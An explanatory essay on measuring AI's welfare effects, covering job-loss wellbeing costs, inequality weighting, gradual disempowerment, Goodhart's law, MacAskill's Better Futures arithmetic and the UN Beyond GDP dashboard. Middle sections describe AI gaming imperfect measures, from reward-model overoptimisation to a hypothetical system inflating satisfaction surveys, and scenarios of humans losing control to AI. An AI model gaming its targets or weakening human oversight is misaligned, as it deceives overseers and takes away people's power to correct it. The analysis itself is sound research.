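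There is little direct evidence on AI. Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025) compared German workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI from 2000 to 2020 and found no sizeable decline in wellbeing or mental health. When they instead measured exposure by workers' own reports of using AI, they found slightly lower life and job satisfaction. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so they provide little evidence about the tools that now worry people.

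The total losses look small next to the gains from AI. If each of the 208,000 people in Goldman's count spent a year out of work, they would lose about 146,000 WELLBYs. Layard and colleagues' estimate of the effect on everyone else would add 437,000. At $17,000 per WELLBY, the total is about $10 billion, compared with the $172 billion a year that Americans gain from using chatbots. The total leaves out lost wages and jobs that employers never filled, but including them might not reverse the result. The comparison also gives a dollar of convenience for a chatbot user the same weight as a dollar of harm to someone who has lost a career.

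### Atkinson's measure

In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure of income that takes distribution into account. It asks what income, if everyone had it, would be as good for society as the actual, unequal distribution. For n people with incomes y₁ to yₙ, this equally distributed equivalent income, or EDE, is:

**EDE = [(y₁^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))**

The parameter ε measures inequality aversion. When ε is 1, the formula is undefined and the geometric mean replaces it. If one person has half the income of another, an extra pound for the poorer person counts twice as much as an extra pound for the richer one when ε is 1, and four times as much when ε is 2.

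Suppose ten people earn 100 each. AI raises the mean to 110, but nine people now earn 90 and one earns 290. With ε at 1, the EDE is the tenth root of 90⁹ × 290, or 101.2, which is a gain over the original 100. With ε at 2, it is 10 / (9/90 + 1/290), or 96.7, which is a loss.

| Inequality aversion (ε) | EDE after AI | Change from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ordinary mean) | 110.0 | Gain |
| 1 | 101.2 | Gain |
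| 1.2 | 100.0 | None |
| 1.3 | 99.5 | Loss |
| 1.4 | 99.0 | Loss |
| 2 | 96.7 | Loss |
| Extremely high | Close to 90 | Loss |

Someone can reach these verdicts without caring about equality for its own sake. Moving money to the rich lowers total wellbeing because of diminishing marginal utility, so a utilitarian, who adds up wellbeing, would use the same formula, with ε equal to the γ in Jones's model of extinction risk.

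The EDE doesn't depend on who holds each income, so it can miss the harm from job losses. Suppose AI cuts a designer's pay from 100 to 60 while the data centre boom raises an electrician's from 60 to 100. The EDE doesn't change, because the same two incomes exist before and after. The calculation leaves out the designer's mortgage, wasted training and any time spent unemployed.

### Priority to the worse off

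Prioritarianism, which Derek Parfit named and developed in the 1990s, gives extra weight to the wellbeing of the badly off. This goes further than the utilitarian argument about money, because prioritarians hold that raising a miserable person's wellbeing does more good than raising a happy person's by the same amount.

Analysts can give concentrated losses of life satisfaction more weight by adding up a curved function of each person's score, such as its square root. Suppose one worker falls from 7 to 5, or 20 workers each fall from 7 to 6.9. Both losses total 2 points. With square roots, the single worker's loss is 0.410 and the combined loss of the 20 is 0.379, so the concentrated harm counts as about 8% worse. A more sharply curved function would widen the difference, and choosing the curve is a moral judgement that survey data cannot settle.

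Parfit contrasted this with valuing equality itself. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that burning the top earner's extra 190 would be an improvement in at least one respect, even though it would help nobody. Prioritarians don't have to accept this, because they still count a loss to a well-off person as a loss. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve have objected that the extra weight makes little sense when only one person is involved. Someone choosing between two risky treatments for themselves can reasonably pick the one with the better expected result, and no worse-off person has a competing claim.

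### What governments do

Governments can approximate these ideas with distributional weights. The 2022 edition of the UK's Green Book gives this formula:

**weight = (median income / person's income)^1.3**

Weighting by income is an optional addition to the standard appraisal. With it, a pound counts as £2.46 for someone on half the median income and 41p for someone on twice the median.

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, to let agencies use similar weights with an exponent of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to reinstate the 2003 version, under which agencies describe who gains and who loses but count every dollar equally in the main total.

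Both exponents are just above the example's break-even value of 1.2, so the AI would be a slight net loss if officials used Atkinson's formula. Applying the weights directly can give a different answer because they suit small changes. If officials weight by starting incomes, all ten people have a weight of 1 and AI brings a net gain of 100. If they weight by final incomes, the winner's gain of 190 counts as only about 41, which is less than the 90 the other nine lose, so AI brings a net loss. Atkinson's formula avoids the choice between starting and final incomes because it compares the whole distribution before and after.

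Weighting gains and losses by income doesn't always favour people who lose their jobs to AI. Under the British formula, a software developer on twice the median income who loses $10,000 would count as losing about $4,100, while a builder on the median income who gains $10,000 would count as gaining the full amount. If Edlich and Slok are right that the lowest earners lose most, weighting makes AI look worse, but it makes AI look better if well-paid office workers lose most.

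### Grow first, redistribute afterwards

Many economists would leave distribution out of AI regulation. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that governments should choose the most efficient rules and help poorer people through taxes and benefits. Redistributing through either rules or taxes discourages work to some extent because it leaves high earners with less, but an inefficient rule also wastes output.

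The example supports them. Banning the AI keeps everyone at 100. If the government instead allows it and taxes the winner 90, it can give the other nine back what they lost and leave the winner with 200, so nobody is worse off. Even if the government wasted half of the money it raised, it would need to raise only 180, which is less than the 190 the winner gained. Blocking a technology to protect incomes looks like a poor choice when a transfer would protect them at lower cost.

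The usual reply is that governments often don't transfer money from the winners to the losers. When Chinese imports cost many American factory workers their jobs in the 1990s and 2000s, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that government payments in the affected areas replaced only a small fraction of the lost income. With AI, the winners may also live in a different country, where the losers' government can't tax them. People whose labour has lost its value may also lose the political influence they need to demand a share. Korinek and McKelvey note that governments can't yet tell from official statistics how much a tax on AI would raise, while revenue from the income and payroll taxes that rich countries rely on would shrink along with wages.

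Money also doesn't replace everything a job provides. Marie Jahoda, who studied an Austrian village in the 1930s after its factory closed, argued that work gives people a daily structure, regular contact with others and a sense of shared purpose. Access to work is also on Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Volunteering and other activities can provide some of these goods, but the evidence on unemployment suggests that most people who lose a job don't easily find them elsewhere.

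The size of this extra loss determines whether full compensation is possible. Suppose AI puts two of the nine losers out of work, and each needs an income 43% above the original 100 to be as satisfied as before. Compensating everyone then costs 90 + (2 × 43) = 176, which the winner can pay out of a gain of 190. With three people out of work, the cost rises to 219, more than the winner gained. Under Layard and colleagues' smaller estimate of the income effect, the winner couldn't fully compensate even one person out of work.

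## Futures in which people survive but lose control

People who lose their jobs to AI can press their government for compensation because it needs their votes, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove most of a government's reasons to listen to its citizens. They call this danger gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their society bit by bit, without any AI seizing power and perhaps without anyone dying.

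### How institutions could stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly without damaging themselves. We hardly notice this dependence because no society has ever been without it. The argument then runs as follows:

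1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, including management, administration and art.
2. Companies and governments that keep people in these roles fall behind rivals that don't.
3. As a system stops needing people, they have less power to steer it, and the people running it have less reason to look after everyone else.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, such as holding attention at any cost, AI earns the reward more effectively.
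5. Failures in one system spread to the others.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence decisions, and may even struggle to feed themselves.

In the economy, people first lose wages and then influence as customers. Companies make what buyers will pay for, so as households' share of spending shrinks, more production serves other companies, governments and AI systems.

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse, but obedient machines would not. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares a state funded by AI with one funded by oil, since neither depends on its citizens' labour for revenue. The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and reported in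 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it still needed its people for almost everything except revenue.

Ideas and customs have so far spread only when people adopted them, which has limited how harmful they could be. If AI systems write most of what people read and keep them company, ideas could spread because they hold attention or suit the AI systems. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the source of the problem, because people absorb from it the values by which they govern the state and the economy. It says that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, but the source it cites dates from 2014. Later evidence is less alarming. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one for three months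 around the 2020 US election, and found no significant change in how polarised they were.

The failures make each other worse because each system normally corrects the others. Voters can ask the state to intervene when employers treat people badly, and people can organise against a state that mistreats them. But a government that relies on AI companies for revenue may allow faster automation, which lowers wages further. Those companies can spend their profits on lobbying, and people who get their news and companionship from the same companies may not object.

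People could begin to lose control while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while leaving value judgements to the AI, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person approves all of it.

### What the usual measures would show

Prosperity could hide a loss of control. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which households receive 60. Output then grows by 10% a year and household income by 2%. After 30 years, output is about 1,745 units and households receive 109. Household income is 81% higher, but its share of output has fallen from 60% to 6%.

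GDP would grow 17-fold, and a count of deaths would stay at zero. Life satisfaction might well rise. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, because people would have a smaller share of influence but wouldn't yet be poorer. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer get what they need. If the price of land rose as fast as total output, these households could afford only about a tenth as much land as before. Cost-of-living statistics would then show the problem, possibly after people had lost the power to respond.

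A capability measure should do better, since Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes taking part in politics. But statisticians usually measure this by things like voter turnout, which could stay at 70% while elected politicians lost the ability to defy the companies that ran their ministries. More useful indicators might be how often policy changes when majority opinion does, or whether officials could switch off an AI system without losing the service it runs.

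*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests rating effective human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and separately estimating how likely people are to lose it permanently. The distinction is helpful because a society with little influence today may still have a way to recover it. However, the scale does not specify whose influence counts, and a country where one person controlled every AI system would still be under human control.

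### Goodhart's law

If a regulator told companies to improve one of these measures, the measure could stop tracking what it stood for. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, while writing about monetary policy, he observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments try to use them for control.

The law holds because there is usually more than one way to change a number. Recorded crime falls when police prevent crimes, but also when they discourage victims from reporting them. The figure probably changes mostly because of crime itself until careers depend on it, which gives police a reason to lower it by whichever method is easiest.

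Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2022 that optimising a language model for an imperfect measure of quality can improve it at first and then make it worse. They used one model's scores as the true standard of quality and trained other models to imitate its judgements. When they optimised a language model to score well with the imitators, its true score rose and then fell, while the imitators' scores kept climbing. More capable AI can optimise for an imperfect measure much more strongly.

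Suppose the UK government paid a company the Treasury's £13,000 for every WELLBY it produced. Raising the reported satisfaction of 50 million adults by half a point for a year would earn the company £325 billion. Better housing and health care might eventually raise satisfaction that much. An AI system looking for the cheapest method could instead ask cheerful questions before the satisfaction question, or persuade people to expect less, creating the adaptive preferences that worried Sen.

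Chatbot companies already face a version of this problem. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for cases where the AI risked distorting users' beliefs or replacing their judgement with its own. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations where this risk was greater. A company that trained its model to maximise ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

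Output can also be manipulated, since GDP counts new data centres as investment whether or not households benefit. The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in 2019 that AI would make society much better at pursuing what it can measure, such as wealth on paper, than what it can't, such as real control over resources. Regulators can reduce the danger by auditing several measures and keeping some of them out of companies' targets.

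### Would owners, voters and aligned AI keep control?

Critics in the LessWrong discussion *Gradual Disempowerment* doubt that people would lose control. Shareholders already profit from companies whose work they barely understand, so one critic expects them to keep profiting when AI runs the companies. Politicians could also win elections by promising to stop a system that starved voters to build more machines. The critic couldn't think of a plausible story that ended with AI in charge instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

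This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but rule by a few rich owners would still disempower people who own no shares. The remedy depends on which forecast is right. Spreading ownership would help against a small group of owners, but it would do little if owners themselves had lost control of their companies.

Other critics argue that aligned AI, AI that does what its user wants, would defend people's interests. It could warn a user that her influence was shrinking and suggest how to organise with others. But a person's wishes can conflict. Someone may want both a secure future and to have nobody question their beliefs, and an obedient assistant can satisfy the second wish at the expense of the first. The most powerful systems may also serve companies and governments, whose aims differ from those of the public. One participant accepts that if only 1%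 of people followed good advice from AI, humanity's control over the future might fall 100-fold, though it would not disappear.

The dispute is partly about who would have such an AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another online discussion, one participant can't tell whether Kulveit and colleagues doubt that everyone would get an AI representative or that having one would be enough. If access is the main problem, governments could provide them much as they provide legal aid.

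Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a sociological objection to Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which nearly every feedback loop makes the problem worse and society slides towards catastrophe without much opposition. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them and fight back. They may even react to events that haven't happened, as when rumours of a bank's failure cause a run that ruins it. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and perhaps major social conflict before AI reaches its full capabilities.

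People seem unlikely to lose control without resisting. But resistance may weaken as automation advances, because a strike works only when the employer needs the strikers. Opposition is therefore most likely to succeed early, while the harm is still small and hard to prove. *Position* similarly argues that governments should legislate on taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

### Is control good in itself?

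In one hypothetical future, an AI system governs a country extremely well. Everyone is healthy, satisfied and free to live as they like, but nobody can overrule or replace the system. If control over society is valuable only because it protects other goods, these people have lost nothing as long as the system keeps governing well.

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say people in these futures are already unfree. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. A slave with a kind master may never receive an order, but the master could give one tomorrow. To be free, the slave needs an enforceable check on the master's power.

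Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will certainly never interfere takes away little or no freedom. In practice, the two views may recommend similar policies for AI. Nobody can be certain how a system will behave for centuries, so people who worry only about the probability of interference also have reason to want a way to stop the system.

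Pettit's idea covers only part of gradual disempowerment, because domination requires someone or something that holds the power, and a market can drift away from human needs with nobody in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a wider classification by the philosopher Adam Bales, in which AI could dominate people (exercise power over them), incapacitate them (weaken their ability to get what they want) or disenfranchise them (play the key role in determining humanity's future). In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales also notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control, which is hard to explain if human control is good regardless of who holds it.

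Some evidence suggests that people value having a say as well as what they get from it. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that residents of Swiss cantons with more direct democracy were more satisfied with their lives, and that foreigners, who couldn't vote, benefited less. But David Dorn and colleagues later found no robust link once they allowed for cultural differences.

The practical case for control is easier to make. Sen observed that functioning democracies with a free press have avoided major famines, because their leaders must face voters and critics. Control also lets people correct a bad choice of measure. If a government maximised life satisfaction for 20 years and then discovered that people had started answering the survey differently, voters could change the policy only if they still had some power over it.

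### The sum in *Better Futures*

A future in which people keep control could still be much worse than it might have been. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with others, asks whether altruists should try to prevent extinction or to improve the futures that survive. MacAskill, a philosopher, sets extinction at 0 and the best future we could realistically reach at 100%. The sum has two parts:

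- S, the chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe that destroys nearly all future value
- F, the average value of the future if we do survive

The expected value of the future is S × F. MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and an average surviving future worth 10%, which gives 8%. Guaranteeing survival would raise the total to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future the best one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. The general formula is:

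**ratio = S × (1 − F) / [(1 − S) × F]**

| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

In the 80% case, the two gains and the existing 8% add up to 82%. Gaining the other 18 points requires solving both problems. If the surviving futures were already perfect, guaranteeing survival would add 20 points instead of 2, so improving the future makes preventing extinction more valuable.

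The ratio also doesn't measure what a given effort would achieve. MacAskill thinks improving surviving futures is probably harder than preventing extinction, so he ranks the two only "in the same ballpark" of priority. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a response by a reader, adds that we can't predict the effects of our actions well enough. For example, a space treaty signed today could prevent people from writing a better one later with the help of AI.

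### Where the 10% comes from

On MacAskill's definition of value, a future is worth 10% if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would not give up even a merely pleasant future for that gamble. The essays describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy people who are free and at peace, with nature restored. Someone who scores this world at 10% must consider it no better than the gamble, with its 90% chance of extinction.

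One argument for such low scores is scale. We could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so if value adds up across space, a wonderful civilisation that filled only our own galaxy would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

The other argument is that one serious flaw can spoil an otherwise good future. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse model this by multiplying factors, which could include happiness, freedom and diversity. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is 0.03. The best realistic future scores about 0.48, so an average future is about 6.5% as good. With an 80% chance of survival, the ratio is about 57.

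If we average the five factors instead of multiplying them, the average future scores 0.5 and the best realistic one about 0.87. The average future then achieves 58% of what is realistically possible, and the ratio falls to about 3. The result depends heavily on whether doing well in one respect can make up for doing badly in another. Multiplication seems right for severe flaws, since freedom is worth little to people in constant agony, but it is too harsh for minor ones, such as a slight lack of variety.

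Value might also have an upper limit, and a common-sense utopia could be close to it. If humanity had an 80% chance of surviving and surviving futures averaged 90% of the maximum value, guaranteeing survival would add 18 percentage points to expected value, while perfecting the surviving futures would add only 8. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most theories with a limit still make it hard for a future to get close to that limit. If a theory scores good and bad things separately, a tiny proportion of suffering across billions of galaxies could outweigh the limited value of everything good.

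### Two ways to average 10%

An average of 10% could mean that every surviving future is worth 10%, or that one in ten is perfect and the rest are worthless. MacAskill counts worthless futures as failures to survive, even if people are still alive in them. In the second case, the chance of survival is therefore 8% instead of 80%, and every surviving future is perfect. Guaranteeing survival would then gain 92 points, while improving surviving futures would gain nothing. The expected value is 8% in both cases, but in the first, improving surviving futures would gain more than guaranteeing survival.

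Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify for the same reason. MacAskill's essays set the cut-off for a near-worthless future at 0.1% of the value of the best one. A future in which humanity is comfortable but permanently powerless would therefore count as a failure to survive if it had 0.05% of that value, and as survival with a poor future if it had 5%.

Under Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which includes permanent and drastic losses of potential as well as extinction. The rule works best if futures are either excellent or nearly worthless. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that many futures lie in between, because groups with different values may divide up the resources of space. In their example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but make all future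 civilisation 5% worse. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice, even though it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of that paper, replies that most ways of permanently setting society's course would destroy more than 90% of its potential, so they would count as existential catastrophes that maxipok already tells us to avoid. Another commenter argues that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to preserve. That is a good practical reason for regulators to treat extinction separately, even if the losses in futures where people survive are larger.

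Some futures could be worse than extinction, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's multiplication leaves them out because every factor is positive. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives the example of people spreading suffering wildlife across the universe. Suppose a future contains 85 units of good and 15 of bad. With equal weights, it scores +70. MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, which puts the score between +25 and −65. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we may not know whether the long-term future is good or bad on balance. If we don't, keeping later generations able to change course is attractive because they may know more than we do.

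### Whether future people count

These sums also depend on whether it is good to create happy people. On the total view it is, because the better population is the one with more wellbeing in total. Derek Parfit showed that this view implies what he called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

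For example, one population might have 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 80 and another a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1, on a scale where 0 means a life with no value to the person living it.

| View | 10 billion people at 80 | 1 trillion people at 1 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 billion | 1,000 billion | Larger |
| Average | 80 | 1 | Smaller |
| Critical level of 2 | 780 billion | −1,000 billion | Smaller |

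The critical-level view counts only wellbeing above a chosen level and subtracts any shortfall. It avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it can imply that creating one miserable person is less bad than creating many people whose wellbeing is just below that level. If the level is 2, adding 100 people with lives at 1 would make the world worse by 100, while adding one person at −50 would make it worse by only 52. No theory avoids every result of this kind, and in 2021 a group of 29 philosophers and economists agreed that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the repugnant conclusion.

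Person-affecting views say that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction would still be terrible, because about 8 billion people would lose the rest of their lives, but the absence of later generations would not add to the loss. These views also greatly weaken MacAskill's sum, where nearly all the value belongs to people who don't exist yet. If disempowerment took 150 years, nobody alive today would suffer from its final stages. The people who would suffer might owe their existence to the policies that led to it, since different people would have been born under different policies. On a strict person-affecting view, those policies were not worse for them.

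Many people also think that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one isn't good. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* explains that supporters of this asymmetry can still value the continued happiness of children who already exist, but deny that creating more happy children makes the world better. For them, the distant future brings mostly risks, so preventing terrible futures matters much more than creating excellent ones.

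### Discounting

A discount rate gives gains and losses less weight the later they come. Discounting money is fairly uncontroversial, because future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Discounting wellbeing is harder to defend, because at 1% a year, one death 2,000 years ago would count as worse than 400 million deaths today.

Even a low discount rate removes most of the distant future's weight from the calculation. At 2% a year, everything after the first century gets about 14% of the total weight. Without discounting, it would get 99.99% if the future lasted a million years.

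MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a policy that makes one year better but makes each of the million years from 2250 onwards worse by half as much. They say someone who discounts at 2% a year from 2100 would accept it. With their numbers, that person should narrowly refuse, because the discounted loss is about 1.2 times the gain. If the damage began in 2270 instead, the discounted loss would be about 0.8 times the gain, and the person should accept. Without discounting, the loss is roughly 500,000 times the gain in either case.

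A better reason to discount future wellbeing is that humanity may not survive to enjoy it. MacAskill's sum already includes that risk through the chance of survival, so discounting for it again would count it twice.

### Animals and digital minds

Most of the measures discussed so far cover only people. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, and suggest that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the improvement in human lives. If so, a future with happy people and much more factory farming could be worse than the present, even though it would score very well on GDP, life satisfaction and deaths prevented.

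AI could lead to digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences or interests of their own. Nobody knows whether such minds will exist, but they could eventually far outnumber people because software is easy to copy. If owners could use them like any other program, the mistreatment of digital minds might become the largest harm in the world. Their value would also depend on the theory of population ethics used. Suppose a company runs billions of happy digital workers, each for a few minutes, and then deletes them. Each life is a small gain under the total view, but may be a loss under a critical-level view because so short a life contains too little wellbeing to reach the critical level.

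Giving digital minds the vote could protect them from mistreatment, but they could soon outnumber human voters and take control of society by legal means. Someone who thinks only human values matter would see this as the same catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues fear. If digital minds count equally with humans, however, it might be ordinary majority rule, and keeping them under permanent human control would be domination.

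## The United Nations dashboard of 31 indicators

Every measure covered so far misses something important, so a regulator might prefer to watch several at once. The United Nations may soon recommend that every government do something similar. Its member states agreed in 2024 to develop measures of progress that complement and go beyond GDP, and in May 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 14 experts to propose a limited set. They included Joseph Stiglitz, who had led the French commission of 2009. Their report, *Counting What Counts* (UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators for governments to publish alongside GDP.

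### What the dashboard contains

The expert group defines progress as wellbeing that is equitable, inclusive and sustainable, and sorts its indicators into four groups:

| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Foundational principles (5) | Deaths in conflict; people reporting discrimination or harassment; women and girls subjected to violence by a partner; greenhouse gas emissions; biodiversity |
| Current wellbeing (14) | Household disposable income; labour underutilisation; time spent on unpaid domestic and care work; healthy life expectancy; low-birthweight babies; children's reading and mathematics; digital skills; homicides; feeling safe walking alone after dark; life satisfaction; loneliness; satisfaction with public services; air pollution in cities; safe drinking water |
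| Equity and inclusion (6) | Wealth share of the richest 1%; income inequality; poverty; women's hourly earnings relative to men's; rural people living near an all-season road; overlapping deprivations |
| Sustainability and resilience (6) | Produced capital, such as buildings and machines; young people not in work, education or training; years of life lost to early death; trust in other people; confidence in the civil service; environmental assets |

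The last group tracks what future wellbeing depends on. A country that cuts down a forest and sells the timber raises its GDP but shrinks its environmental assets.

Almost half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015, so many countries can start publishing them now. Others have large gaps in their data. Only 18% of countries have data on satisfaction with public services, and the biodiversity series ends in 2014. In early 2026, the latest figures for healthy life expectancy were from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A regulator who relied on the dashboard to detect harm from AI could be using data that is several generations of models out of date.

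The group chose no indicators for "enablers", such as technology, research and effective government, because it wanted the dashboard to show only outcomes. It also left out torture and forced disappearances, arguing that numbers can't properly capture them and that they call for legal safeguards and qualitative monitoring. The dashboard omits effects on other countries because nobody has a comprehensive way to measure them yet. That is a serious gap for AI governance, since a model built in one country can harm people in another.

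### What it would show about AI

The expert group expects AI to affect every area of its framework and says AI could bring much faster productivity growth, mass unemployment and new weapons. It calls judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "myopic". But none of the 31 indicators measures AI directly. The closest is the share of people with digital skills, which the group admits does not fully capture who gains from digital technology and who is at risk.

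The dashboard would capture some of the harms described in earlier sections. Labour underutilisation includes people who want a job but have stopped looking, who are not counted in the unemployment rate. The share of young people not in work, education or training would include graduates who never find a first job, but not those who settle for a badly paid one.

Loneliness is on the dashboard too, but the survey that measures it may be too small to detect the effect of chatbots. Suppose 20% of people say they felt lonely for much of the previous day, and AI makes everyone lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, the size of the effect in the ChatGPT deactivation trial. If loneliness follows a bell curve, the share would rise to about 23%. The Gallup poll that supplies the data typically has 1,000 respondents a year, so a change of 3 points could easily be chance.

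The Dutch benefits scandal would barely show here either, adding at most 0.3 percentage points to the share of people reporting discrimination. Averages also hide whether the same people lose in several ways at once. If 20% of a country's people are jobless, 20% are ill and 20% are lonely, separate indicators would give the same results whether these were the same people or three different groups. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) argue for adding measures that count how many deprivations each person has. The dashboard includes one, but it was designed for poverty in developing countries and covers health, schooling and basic living standards.

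The dashboard would not show catastrophic risk. If an AI system had a 10% chance of killing everyone next year, all 31 indicators could stay the same until the catastrophe happened, so a regulator would still need risk assessments like the ones California requires.

### Objections and negotiations

United Nations University's *Moving Beyond GDP*, written in January 2026 in response to the group's interim report, objects to treating governance only as an enabler. It calls for measuring equity, participation and trust in government as parts of wellbeing, using surveys as well as facts such as voter turnout. It also calls for measuring how governments treat other countries.

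The final dashboard includes satisfaction with public services and confidence in the civil service, but neither measures whether people can influence decisions. An automated benefits office could be fast, polite and popular even if no citizen or elected politician could overrule it. If having a say is good in itself, as some philosophers in the last section believe, it is an outcome and belongs on the dashboard under the group's own rule, though voter turnout alone would not measure it.

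Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed 13 responses to the report and found broad agreement that GDP is insufficient but little on what should come next. Some respondents worried that governments would struggle to set priorities with 31 indicators and would go back to GDP because it is simple.

According to a United Nations transcript of the first consultation, on May 7, 2026, Pakistan complained that deaths in conflict are too narrow a measure of peace. Russia objected to subjective indicators, and China asked for more weight on objective ones. Removing the subjective indicators would remove life satisfaction and loneliness, the two indicators most likely to detect harm from chatbots.

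Many middle-income countries hope the new indicators will help them qualify for cheap loans, but Canada, Australia and New Zealand don't see this as the indicators' main purpose. Russia fears that low scores could cost countries financing.

The talks are still at an early stage. The United Nations (2026) received more than 160 submissions over the summer and sent governments a summary paper in September. Some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single index. The process resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia with consultations that should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Such resolutions do not normally bind governments. Countries can also act without one, and Mexico has already mapped 21 of the 31 indicators.

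### Goods without a common unit

The expert group could not agree on a headline number either. It notes that combining indicators always involves value judgements, and some philosophers think these judgements may have no single right answer.

Value pluralists believe that several things, such as friendship, freedom and knowledge, are good in themselves and cannot all be reduced to one. Many add that some goods are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, when neither seems better. If the careers were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. But many people would find the decision just as hard, which suggests that the careers were not equal. A single index can't represent options that are neither equal nor ranked, because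 any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

Incommensurable goods can still be compared in some cases. A career that is worse in every respect is worse overall, and a huge gain in one good can justify a tiny loss of another. Comparison is difficult in the cases between these two, which include most regulatory disputes.

A dashboard suits pluralists because it leaves every good in its own unit and hides no trade-offs, but it doesn't settle them. *On dashboards and indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2026) argues that anyone who uses a dashboard to make consistent decisions must be ranking its dimensions, and that a number could represent the ranking. Suppose a chatbot feature would raise convenience by 3 points and lower social contact by 1 point. A regulator who blocks it because of the lost contact has implicitly given contact at least three times the weight of convenience.

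Pluralists can reply that decisions about incommensurable goods need not be consistent. Someone could reasonably choose law today and music in ten years. This reply is less convincing for a public authority, because companies need to know what rules to expect and people who lose out deserve a reason. Fleurbaey, an economist who advised the expert group, recommends publishing an index and a dashboard together, so that people can get an overall verdict from the index and see what caused it in the dashboard.

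### Turning three scores into one

Suppose AI system A scores 9 out of 10 for practical help, 9 for users' mood and 2 for their social contact. System B scores 6 on all three. The better system depends on how the scores are combined:

| Method | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add and divide by three) | 6.7 | 6 | A |
| Geometric mean (multiply and take the cube root) | 5.5 | 6 | B |
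| Minimum (lowest score only) | 2 | 6 | B |

With an arithmetic mean, a high score can fully offset a low one. With a geometric mean, it can offset it only partly, and with the minimum, it can't offset it at all.

The weights matter as much as the averaging method. If practical help and mood equally split the weight not given to social contact, B scores higher on the arithmetic mean only when social contact has more than 43% of the weight. On the geometric mean, B scores higher when social contact has more than 27%. Equal weighting gives social contact 33%, which is between these thresholds, so the two means rank B differently.

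Smaller design choices can also reverse the result. If the designer splits practical help into two indicators, A scores 9, 9, 9 and 2, and wins on the geometric mean by 6.2 to 6. A also wins narrowly if the designer sets the bottom of the scale 4 points lower, which adds 4 to every score.

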